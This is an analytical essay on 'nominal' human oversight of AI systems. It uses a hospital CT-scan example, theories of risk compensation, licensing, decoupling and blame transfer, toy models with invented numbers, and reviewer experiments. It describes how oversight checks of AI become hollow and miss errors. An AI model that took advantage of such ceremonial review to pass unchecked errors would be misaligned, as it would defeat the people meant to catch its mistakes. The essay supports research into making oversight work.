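# Effects of nominal human oversight on organisational risk-taking with AI

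## What nominal oversight is and what has to be compared

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person or group to monitor an AI system and to correct, block or stop it when it goes wrong. Legislators treat it as one of the main safeguards against AI errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight, and the European Union's AI Act makes it compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. But an overseer can hold the post and still approve nearly everything. Oversight of this kind may do little good, and it may do harm if it leads the people who run the organisation to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

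Two hypothetical hospitals use the same AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The task comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which lists missed findings, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment among the dangers. One hospital sends the tool's results to the treating team without review and tells everyone so. The other requires a doctor to sign every result before it takes effect, but she signs each one within seconds and changes almost none in a year. Patients at both hospitals face nearly the same errors, unless her signature has changed how the second hospital uses the tool.

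There are real cases similar to that of the signing doctor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays accounts, from Human Rights Watch and others, of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The officers reportedly confirmed mainly a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had reached its classification.

### Substantive, nominal and openly absent oversight

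Oversight is substantive when the overseers have the information, time, skill, authority and motive to change outcomes, and sometimes do. It is nominal when it exists formally but rarely or never changes an outcome. It is openly absent when an organisation has no such check and does not claim to have one. A hospital that advertises a review nobody carries out also counts as having nominal oversight, because it offers the same reassurance as the hospital with the signing doctor.

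A check's catch rate is the share of harmful errors that it detects and stops. The signing doctor's true catch rate is close to zero, but her colleagues may believe it is much higher.

The doctor's signature is still required, which causes confusion. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, which is a human step the process needs to produce a decision, from a switch, which lets someone outside the process stop or alter a decision that would otherwise go through. The doctor is a gate, but they argue that oversight requires both a switch and a person whom the organisation has prepared and positioned to watch the system and substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but does not oversee the system. An operator who approves no individual decisions but watches closely and can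 halt the system may protect people better.

A low rate of changes does not prove that a check is nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a reviewer who passes most outputs unchanged may be reviewing a very good model or may be approving them without properly checking. Similarly, Baum and Laux note that a watchful overseer who never intervenes still counts, because she would have stopped a defective output. The two cases differ in how the reviewer responds to a wrong result, which an organisation can test by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

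### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name four things a person needs to do this: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A check can become nominal if the person lacks any one of them.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The signing doctor lacks it if the treating team acts before her signature arrives, or if the software logs her objection and forwards the result anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such arrangements "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work. Halting a production line is expensive, but it is still a real option because the line does stop.

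Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. A doctor who sees an AI tool's probability score but never opens the scan cannot tell a missed bleed from a healthy brain. She does not need perfect knowledge, and how much she needs depends on the task.

In this account, self-control is the capacity to decide on an action and follow through with it. Fatigue or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. That person fails as an overseer despite having the controls and the data. A doctor reading her four-hundredth scan of the night is in much the same position.

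An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and give other interests their proper weight. Paying doctors per signature works against this. Requiring a written justification for every override does too, since a doctor who doubts that she can defend her objection may let the result stand. Sterz and colleagues also describe a recruiter who has to guard against unfair rankings while inviting only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

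Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By this definition, a doctor who could not stop the result, could not see the scan or could not stay attentive is not morally responsible for a missed bleed, even though her name is on the result. Sterz and colleagues caution against inferring legal liability from their definition, but the mismatch between being named and being morally responsible helps to explain why a nominal check could be useful to an organisation that expects blame.

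Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Many real checks presumably fall between the doctor's signature and a careful second reading.

Green doubts that better working conditions would make most of these checks effective. The article cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. If this holds widely, some checks are nominal because the people assigned to the job cannot do it, and more time or authority would change little.

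### Checks hollow by design and checks that decay

Some human checks cannot work because the organisation adds a signature to show a regulator or customer that a human is involved, then gives the signatory a few seconds per case. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a product look good and leaves out what the human can actually do. They add that rules which exempt systems with a human role give companies a reason to describe their systems that way.

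Other checks worked at first but weakened over time. When a tool performs well for months, the reviewer reasonably turns her attention to other duties. If nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking, also weakens review. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, names two conditions under which review becomes ceremonial: overloaded reviewers and output that reads fluently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, ask their users for approval so often that the users stop reading the requests. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge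 it and lose track of what the system is doing. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation.

The difference matters for risk-taking because a check that has decayed still has a good early record. Managers who extend the tool to harder cases in its third year may be relying on the share of errors the check caught in the first year. A check that was ineffective from the start has no such record, and whoever set it up probably knew it would catch little. Organisation theorists call a gap between formal structures and daily practice decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes this from a gap between means and ends, in which staff carry out the policy but it achieves little. The signing doctor's case is a gap between means and ends, because she follows her procedure exactly.

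### Insiders who believe in the check and insiders who know better

Safety researchers use the term "probative blindness" for activities that would not reveal danger if it were present, and so give unwarranted assurance to the people who run them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, find such activities both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Regulators tend to assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also reveal danger.

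An insider who believes a hollow check works may take more risk because the activity seems safer (risk compensation), or may watch their own conduct less closely because someone else is now responsible for doing so (organisational licensing). An insider who knows the check is hollow gets no such reassurance, but may still value it as protection against blame. Both can easily be found in the same hospital, where the doctor knows how long she spends on each scan, while the board sees a report that a physician reviewed every result. Evidence that "the organisation" trusted its check therefore needs to identify who trusted it and whether that person decided how much risk to take.

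### Risk-taking, harm and the three-way comparison

Risk-taking is how much hazardous activity an organisation undertakes and how little it spends on guarding against it. Harm is what results. The two can move in opposite directions, as a simple calculation shows:

errors reaching patients = scans left to the AI × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose three hospitals each take 2,000 scans a month and decide how many to leave to the tool, which errs on one scan in a hundred. Radiologists read the rest and, for simplicity, make no mistakes. All the figures are invented.

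| Hospital | Scans left to the AI | Errors by the AI | Catch rate | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, openly | 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Nominal check | 1,200 | 12 | 5% | 11.4 |
| Substantive check | 2,000 | 20 | 60% | 8 |

The hospital with the substantive check takes the most risk but does the least harm. Its managers have used a working safeguard to do more, which may be sensible. The hospital with the nominal check takes only a little more risk than the one with no check, but its patients suffer the most harm. If it had kept to 1,000 scans, 9.5 errors would have reached patients, and the token signature would have been slightly better than no check.

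By the same formula, if the error rate stays fixed, a nominal check becomes worse than none once the volume of scans grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − catch rate). At a catch rate of 5 per cent, growth of about 5.3 per cent is enough. At 60 per cent, the hospital could leave two and a half times as many scans to the tool before its patients were worse off. A weak check therefore needs only a small change in behaviour to do net harm, but that change still has to occur. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors shows that the catch rate is low. It doesn't show whether the hospital leaves more scans to the tool, or whether managers cut back on testing it, which would raise the error rate.

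Many arguments about human oversight omit this step. Green infers from the weakness of human reviewers that oversight policies give "a false sense of security" and legitimise flawed algorithms. The most telling example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. Green objects that the court, which was unwilling to allow the tool without human oversight, had little evidence for allowing it with oversight. The case does show that permission to use the tool depended on a human check. But documents and cases cannot establish whether courts would have used such tools less if nobody had been able to point to the judge, and Green's article does not measure this.

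The question therefore requires comparing organisations that have no check, a nominal check or a substantive check. Comparing nominal with substantive checks shows what an organisation loses when its reviewers stop reviewing. Only comparing organisations that have nominal checks with those that openly have none can show whether a nominal check is worse than no check. Studies that compare "oversight" with "no oversight" without establishing whether the oversight worked combine nominal and substantive checks, so benefits from the substantive ones can hide harm from the nominal ones.

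### The selection effect

Even a study with all three groups could mislead, because organisations do not adopt checks at random. Adopters may already differ from non-adopters before the measure is introduced, which is called a selection effect. For example, the hospital with the signing doctor may have introduced her signature because it already relied on the tool for its most dangerous cases. It would then show more risk-taking than its neighbour, even though the signature caused none of it. The bias would run the other way if cautious hospitals were more likely to add signatures.

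Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, found a similar pattern in a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies, where agencies that already did more community policing were more likely to adopt a formal policy on it. Someone comparing agencies with and without the policy could therefore mistake earlier conduct for an effect of the policy. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same organisations before and after they adopt a check, alongside similar organisations that do not adopt one. This helps less when an organisation adopts the check as part of a plan to expand.

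### Names for the problem in 2026

Several papers from 2026 use different terms for nominal oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight", an arrangement that appears supervised but in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Their perspective piece does not estimate how common this is. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, list "Human Oversight Nominalism" among 37 risks that arise where AI systems hold their own access rights inside companies. They define it as assigning people to oversee AI without equipping or enabling them to do so, and rate its severity "High". The rating combines impact and likelihood and rests on expert judgment, which they say they have not validated against large-scale incident data. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing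 harm but lack the agency to do so.

None of these papers measures whether organisations with such a check take more risk. The measurements they propose mostly concern the reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking review time, the detection of planted errors, and the rates of override and escalation. Wilson and colleagues want to survey practitioners on how often they override an AI system and how often they go along with it. Such data would help establish the catch rate. A study of risk-taking would also have to record how many cases managers hand to the tool, how dangerous those cases are, and how much managers keep spending on testing it.

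## Why a token check could raise risk, and why it could lower it

The doctor's signature can leave patients worse off only if it changes how someone at her hospital acts. An economist, two groups of sociologists and an anthropologist have each described a way this could happen, mostly in work on other subjects: car safety, bank derivatives, the structure of bureaucracies and the aftermath of accidents.

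### Risk compensation

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman asked how drivers would respond. Drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast, such as a shorter trip, against the harm they would suffer in a crash. A seat belt reduces that harm, so a driver can rationally drive faster. Crashes then become more frequent, though each is less deadly for the people inside the car. Pedestrians face more crashes and get no added protection.

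Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, judged the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since regulation began. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). He was most confident in his finding that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

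Other researchers disagreed about the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, countered with several studies in which belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour by drivers, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

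A token check gives almost no protection, so it takes much less extra risk-taking to cancel its benefit than to cancel that of a working seat belt. However, drivers put on their seat belts themselves every day, while the manager who decides how many scans to leave to the AI tool may hardly think about the signature that serves as the check. Risk compensation occurs only if she has some belief about the share of errors the check catches and acts on it. If she does, patients bear the added risk, as pedestrians do in Peltzman's account of car safety rules.

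### Organisational licensing

People who have just shown themselves to be decent sometimes feel freer to behave badly, which psychologists call moral licensing. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, demonstrated it in three experiments. In one, participants who had been given a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, distinguish two explanations: earlier good conduct may make the later act look innocent (moral credentials), or it may offset that act (moral credits). Researchers dispute how general the effect is. After correcting for publication bias, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, found it only among participants observed by other people.

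*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study of American banks led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, applied the idea to organisations. It suggests that when banks appointed chief risk officers, the managers of trading desks did less to police their own risky behaviour. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell's explanation is that the new post signalled to everyone else that someone elsewhere was already dealing with risk.

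Organisational licensing differs from the laboratory effect, in which the same person earns the licence and uses it. In the bank, a chief executive makes the appointment and a trader relaxes, although the trader has done nothing virtuous. The trader just has a reason to think that managing risk is now someone else's job, which requires no moral psychology. Good evidence for moral licensing would therefore not establish organisational licensing, which could exist even if moral licensing turned out to be weak.

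It also differs from risk compensation in that it can raise risk even if the organisation uses AI no more than before. Suppose ward doctors used to glance at each scan before acting on the AI tool's result, but stop because a colleague now signs for it. More errors then get past the ward, even if the hospital sends the same number of scans through the tool.

Dobbin offers a second explanation for what happened at the banks, which is that risk experts arrived wanting to maximise risk-adjusted returns and so favoured the new derivatives. A risk officer who steers a bank into derivatives has real influence, so the post is not token. If risk rises after an organisation appoints an overseer, the cause may be a token check that made others careless or a powerful overseer who wanted more risk.

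### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations have many formal structures with little bearing on their daily work because those structures give them legitimacy. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that conforms gains support and resources whether or not the structure improves its work. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without evidence that they work. Adopting an accepted technique, they write, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". A rule that a doctor must sign every AI result would do both.

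Such rules often clash with practical demands. A hospital cannot have a doctor study every scan at length and also send every result within minutes. It could say openly that the formal structure does not fit the work, but Meyer and Rowan think this would undermine its legitimacy, which may be one reason why few organisations would want to admit that they have no check. The more stable solution is to keep the structure, let the work depart from it, and avoid looking closely at either. Managers delegate to professionals, assume good faith, and lose sight of performance data. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. They predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection by their own managers and by outsiders. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies tend to go along with this, since they also find it easier to accept credentials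 at face value.

Langevoort (2016) describes something similar in corporate compliance, where consultants and vendors sell programmes to directors as self-protection, although nobody knows how well the programmes work.

Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling explains how a false belief can last. If a hospital never plants known errors among the doctor's cases, it never learns what share of errors she catches, and its board can go on believing for years that the share is high. Decoupling alone does not predict that an organisation will take more risk, and Meyer and Rowan do not claim that it does. They also decline to say whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

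### Blame transfer

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame after an accident, which protects the technology rather than the person. This may happen intentionally or unintentionally.

Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and plant managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

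The Air France case shows how a formal rule can produce the same result. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. But under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

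These operators were more than a token presence, and they did make serious mistakes. A reviewer who signs off in seconds is even easier to blame, because she is close to the decision, her name is on the record, and she had little chance of preventing the error. But some accidents produce no crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software and the manufacturer. Elish notes that the story came out slowly, after months of inquiry had assigned fault, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction.

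Elish does not take the further step of linking blame to risk-taking. If managers foresee that a reviewer will absorb the blame for an accident, they have less to lose from one and may take more risks. Elish studies public perceptions of blame in America, leaves theories of legal liability aside, and does not measure how organisations behave before accidents. Perceptions could still affect how much compensation an organisation pays, because injured people who think they were at fault may never claim it. Elish also reports a possible counterexample, in which Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human at the last moment. Google could have kept a human in the car to take the blame, but it moved away from that design.

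### A model with belief and blame

A small model shows how much each of these routes requires. Let *a* be the amount of work that a hospital leaves to its AI tool. The benefit is 10*a* − *a*²/2, so the first cases are worth nearly 10 each and later ones less, because the hospital starts with the cases that suit the tool best. Without a check, each unit of work causes harm of 8. A check with catch rate *c* reduces this to 8(1 − *c*). The hospital does not observe *c* and plans with a believed rate *c′*, so it chooses *a* to maximise

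10*a* − *a*²/2 − 8(1 − *c′*)*a*

One more unit of work adds 10 − *a* to the benefit and 8(1 − *c′*) to the expected harm. The hospital expands until these are equal, which gives

*a* = 10 − 8(1 − *c′*)

Net value is the benefit minus the actual harm, whoever suffers it. In the first four rows below, the hospital pays for all the harm it causes. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Believed rate | True rate | Activity | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
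|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Weak check, thought strong | 0.75 | 0.1 | 8 | 48 | 57.6 | −9.6 |
| Strong check, thought strong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8 | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Weak check, known to be weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| Weak check, known to be weak, hospital pays 40% of harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.12 | 45.9 | 51.3 | −5.4 |

The hospital that overrates its check uses the tool four times as much as the hospital without one, and causes more than three times the harm. If the check were as good as the hospital thinks, the same amount of use would cause no more harm than the hospital without a check causes, and would be worth far more.

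Between these extremes, whether the check helps depends on whether one measures net value or harm. At an activity of 8, the harm is 64(1 − *c*). Net value exceeds the no-check level of 2 once the true catch rate is above about 0.28, but harm stays above the no-check level of 16 until the true rate reaches 0.75. If the check really catches half the errors, the hospital and its patients taken together gain from it, but more patients are injured than with no check.

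A hospital that knows its check is weak also expands a little, and harm rises from 16 to about 20. Net value rises too, because the extra work is worth more than the harm it does. An increase in harm after a check is added therefore does not prove that the hospital overestimated the check. If the true rate is 0.1, net value falls below its level without a check only when the hospital believes the rate is above about 0.34.

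#### When insiders know the check is weak

Now suppose everyone at the hospital knows that the check catches one error in ten. But because of the check, the doctor takes the blame or injured patients do not claim, so the hospital pays for only 40 per cent of the harm. Its cost per unit is 0.4 × 8 × 0.9 = 2.88, so it chooses *a* = 10 − 2.88 = 7.12. Harm is about 51, nearly as much as when the hospital was deceived.

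This benefits the hospital, which keeps about 25 after paying its share of the harm, compared with 2 when it has no check. Other people bear a loss of about 31. The hospital also has less reason to improve the check. Raising the catch rate from 0.1 to 0.75 would be worth about 28 to a hospital that pays for all its harm, but only about 17 to one that pays for 40 per cent of it both before and after the improvement. A hospital that already believes its rate is 0.75 would pay nothing to reach that figure.

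#### Which assumptions drive the results

Activity responds very strongly in this model because the unchecked harm of 8 offsets most of a benefit that starts at 10. If the number of scans cannot grow, for example because the hospital already runs every scan through the tool, activity stays at 2 and the token check slightly reduces total harm, from 16 to 14.4.

The model also assumes that the hospital doesn't learn from its results. The deceived hospital expects harm of 16 but causes 57.6, and it would soon notice the difference if it counted its missed bleeds. Its false belief can last if harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace, or if staff avoid collecting the figures, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

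The blame result depends on who would pay if there were no check. In the table, an openly unchecked hospital is assumed to pay for everything. If missed bleeds seldom lead to claims, so that this hospital also pays only 40 per cent, it chooses an activity of 6.8 and causes harm of 54.4, slightly more than the 51.3 under the token check. Shifting blame to a reviewer therefore increases harm only if the organisation escapes costs that it would have paid had it openly had no reviewer.

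Licensing changes the harm per unit before the check, which the table holds fixed. If ward doctors relax and this harm rises from 8 to 9, total harm at an activity of 2 becomes 9 × 0.9 × 2 = 16.2, just above the level with no check, even though the hospital has not expanded its activity.

Finally, the no-check hospital in the table is free to use the tool. If a court or regulator would forbid unchecked use, as the court in *Loomis* was inclined to do, a hospital without a token check would not use the tool, so the tool would cause no harm there. All the effects of using the tool, good and bad, would then be due to the token check.

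### How a token check can become a real one

The same article by Meyer and Rowan also gives a reason to expect less risk. They say that when staff commit themselves to the official picture through displays of confidence, they also commit themselves to making things work "backstage", through informal coordination that the rules do not mention. For example, a doctor whose job is to sign may start telephoning the ward about results that bother her, even though her procedure allows no time for the calls and nobody records them. Meyer and Rowan suggest that the good faith created by ceremony may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

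Formal structures also bring in people with their own training and ambitions. Langevoort mentions, as a criticism, that in-house compliance staff want more resources and status. But a reviewer who wants status has a reason to seek the power to stop things. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of chief risk officers, describes how the risk function gained influence in some banks. In some it became a strategic adviser with a voice in key business decisions, and in others a strategic controller, with risk management formally built into how the bank measured performance. People who gain this power may not use it to reduce risk. Dobbin's risk experts, for example, favoured derivatives. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, an overseer can acquire causal power and still lack fitting intentions.

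Public commitments can constrain people as well as free them. Merritt and colleagues leave open when past good behaviour has each effect. A board that has told patients a physician reviews every result may feel obliged to make this true, or may fear someone finding out that it isn't.

That fear is more reasonable if somebody is likely to check. According to Langevoort, government enforcers now see policing compliance as their job. A hospital that claims oversight has made a promise that enforcers, journalists and claimants can test, while an openly unchecked hospital has made none. In the model, this scrutiny would raise the hospital's share of the harm. If a court punished a hollow check so heavily that the hospital paid 1.2 times the harm, the hospital would choose an activity of 1.36 and cause harm of about 9.8, below the 16 with no check. A token check can therefore lower the hospital's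 share through blame transfer or raise it through enforcement, depending on how courts and regulators treat the check.

A token check can also make it easier to introduce a real one later. A hospital that already sends every result to a doctor has the post, the software and the habit of waiting for her review. It can make the check real by giving her more time and fewer scans. A hospital with no check has to set all of this up first, perhaps during a scandal.

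If a token check does improve, a bad start may be worth it. In the table, compared with having no check, a hospital that overrates its check loses 11.6 in net value per period, and a hospital with a strong check gains 30. Two good periods would therefore make up for five bad ones in net value. They would not offset the injuries from the bad periods, because a hospital with a strong check still causes as much harm as one with no check.

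How often token checks become real ones is an empirical question, but Meyer and Rowan's work helps us guess where it will happen. They place organisations on a continuum. At one end, outsiders can easily judge the output and gain the right to inspect it. At the other, nobody can readily tell good work from bad, and the organisation survives because people have confidence in it. Token checks should therefore become real fastest where errors are visible. A missed brain bleed usually becomes obvious, but a recruiter who approves a hiring tool's rejection of a good applicant may never learn of the mistake, because the applicant goes elsewhere.

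### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

In the theories so far, a token check does no harm until someone reacts to it. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the stronger claim that adding formal governance can itself reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems. The article calls this inversion, and it extends Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, in which the formal structure drifts away from the work.

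Frimpong gives four mechanisms. Authority fragments when compliance, legal, risk, ethics and technology departments each get part of the job. Organisations add symbolic bodies, such as advisory committees with no veto. Control passes to outside vendors while the organisation stays accountable. People with oversight roles hesitate to act because they fear liability or are unsure who may decide. The effect should be strongest where AI systems are complex, dependence on vendors is heavy and internal authority was already weak.

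In the model, fragmentation and paralysis could raise harm even if nobody took more risk. If five departments must agree before anyone can switch off a faulty tool, the tool runs for longer than it would if a single engineer could switch it off. Formal oversight would then leave the organisation less able to stop errors than it was with no formal check. Dispersing authority has this effect when the rules require everyone to agree. A hospital in which any of five people can stop the tool alone is probably safer than one in which only one person can.

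Other parts of the hypothesis are weaker. The proposition on symbolic governance is only that visible structures grow without a proportionate gain in control, which is compatible with a small gain and hard to distinguish from ordinary decoupling. The proposition on vendors mainly concerns buying AI from outside, which would weaken control with or without committees. The central proposition is nearly circular. Frimpong predicts inversion in organisations that expand formal governance without concentrating operational authority, but also lists low concentration of authority among the signs by which a researcher would recognise inversion.

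Frimpong calls the propositions exploratory, tests none of them, and does not claim that inversion occurs everywhere. The article cites an earlier mapping of AI governance roles by Frimpong and a co-author, which found that many are advisory and poorly established. That mapping describes weak oversight at one point in time, so it cannot show that oversight weakened control. A test would also have to account for selection, because regulators press hardest on sectors such as banking and healthcare, where AI systems are complex and hard to control anyway. Until someone tracks organisations as they add oversight, the hypothesis is best read as a list of ways in which adding committees could backfire. It is about control and does not directly predict how much risk an organisation chooses to take.

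### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of these theories predict more harm after a token check is introduced, so researchers cannot use a rise in harm to tell them apart. The theories differ more clearly on who changes their behaviour and on what happens when insiders learn how little the check catches.

| Theory | After a token check arrives | If insiders learn the true catch rate |
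|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Managers hand more or harder cases to the AI | Managers pull back |
| Organisational licensing | Colleagues drop their own checks, even at constant volume | Colleagues resume their checks, if they had been relying on the reviewer |
| Decoupling alone | Risk stays the same and tests of the check stay rare | Managers resist the test or leave its results unused |
| Blame transfer | Managers hand over more cases where the reviewer would take the blame | No change |
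| Symbol becoming real | Vetoes, budget and catch rate grow over several years | Pressure to improve the check grows |
| Governance inversion | Stopping a faulty system takes longer with each added layer | No clear prediction |

An organisation could run the most useful test itself by planting known errors among the reviewer's cases, telling the managers who set the case volume how many the reviewer caught, and watching whether they change it. Managers who had trusted the check should reduce the volume, while those who valued it as protection from blame should leave it unchanged and might object to a written record of the result. If the board trusts the reviewer's signature but the head of radiology already knows the check is weak, only the board would learn from the result, so risk should fall only if the board sets the volume.

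The predictions reverse when liability changes instead. If a court rules that the doctor's signature no longer protects the hospital from liability, blame transfer predicts that managers will immediately use the tool less, even though the doctor catches as many errors as before. Risk compensation predicts little change, unless managers also learn from the ruling how weak the check is. They might, since a trial would probably reveal how long she spent on each scan.

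Whether a study supports the more hopeful theory may depend on its timing. A study that ends a year after the check is introduced could record the early expansion but miss a later improvement, while one that begins after ten years could find a strong check but miss the people it failed before then. The selection effect could also skew the results, since organisations with poor records may adopt a check as a "smoke screen", as critics of industry safety schemes allege.

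## Do human checks on AI catch errors? Experiments with reviewers

A hospital will rely too heavily on its AI tool if it believes its reviewers catch three in four of the tool's errors when they actually catch one in ten. Experimenters can measure the true share because they know which outputs are wrong. They have not studied a representative sample of real checks, so nobody knows how many are nominal in practice. But many experiments have given people full authority to overrule an AI system, and in most of them people missed much of what a check is supposed to catch.

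### Frequent overrides that missed discrimination

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would stop an AI from discriminating.

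The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

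The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or repaid more. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

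The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, and rated them equally fair. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and it shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The shift against women was clearest among male professionals. Professionals working without AI had favoured women. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but Germans who used it still preferred German applicants.

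The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), found that professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss, so deference to the machine does not explain the results above. Ignoring the advice cost them money. Lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 points per loan and would have got 120 by always taking its advice. Recruiters with the same AI hired people who managed 60 sums, while its recommended applicants managed 65. Professionals without AI did about as well as those with it, and no better than if they had picked at random. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

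These professionals overruled the AI very often, so their oversight was not nominal like that of the doctor who signs everything. But they overruled fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice, so a manager who judged the check by its override rate would have thought it stronger than it was.

The experiment may overstate the failure, because it paid people for picking strong performers and not for being fair. Following the generic AI would have earned them more than following the fair one. But employers often pay in the same way. Thirteen of the professionals were interviewed afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted to know when they should override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

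How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. Surveys that ask practitioners how often they override an AI system, as Wilson and colleagues propose, may therefore reveal little about how the check works in practice.

### Automation bias and rare errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls the two kinds of error that automation bias leads to omission and commission. A doctor makes an error of omission if she misses a bleed because the tool did not highlight it, and an error of commission if she orders treatment for a nonexistent bleed because the tool reported one.

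Experienced specialists make such errors too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

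The type of task may partly explain why radiologists trusted a machine too much while recruiters and lenders trusted one too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of what people will do. The same person can also show both tendencies. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy they identified let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, openly without a human check, and sent people only the uncertain ones, along with its predictions.

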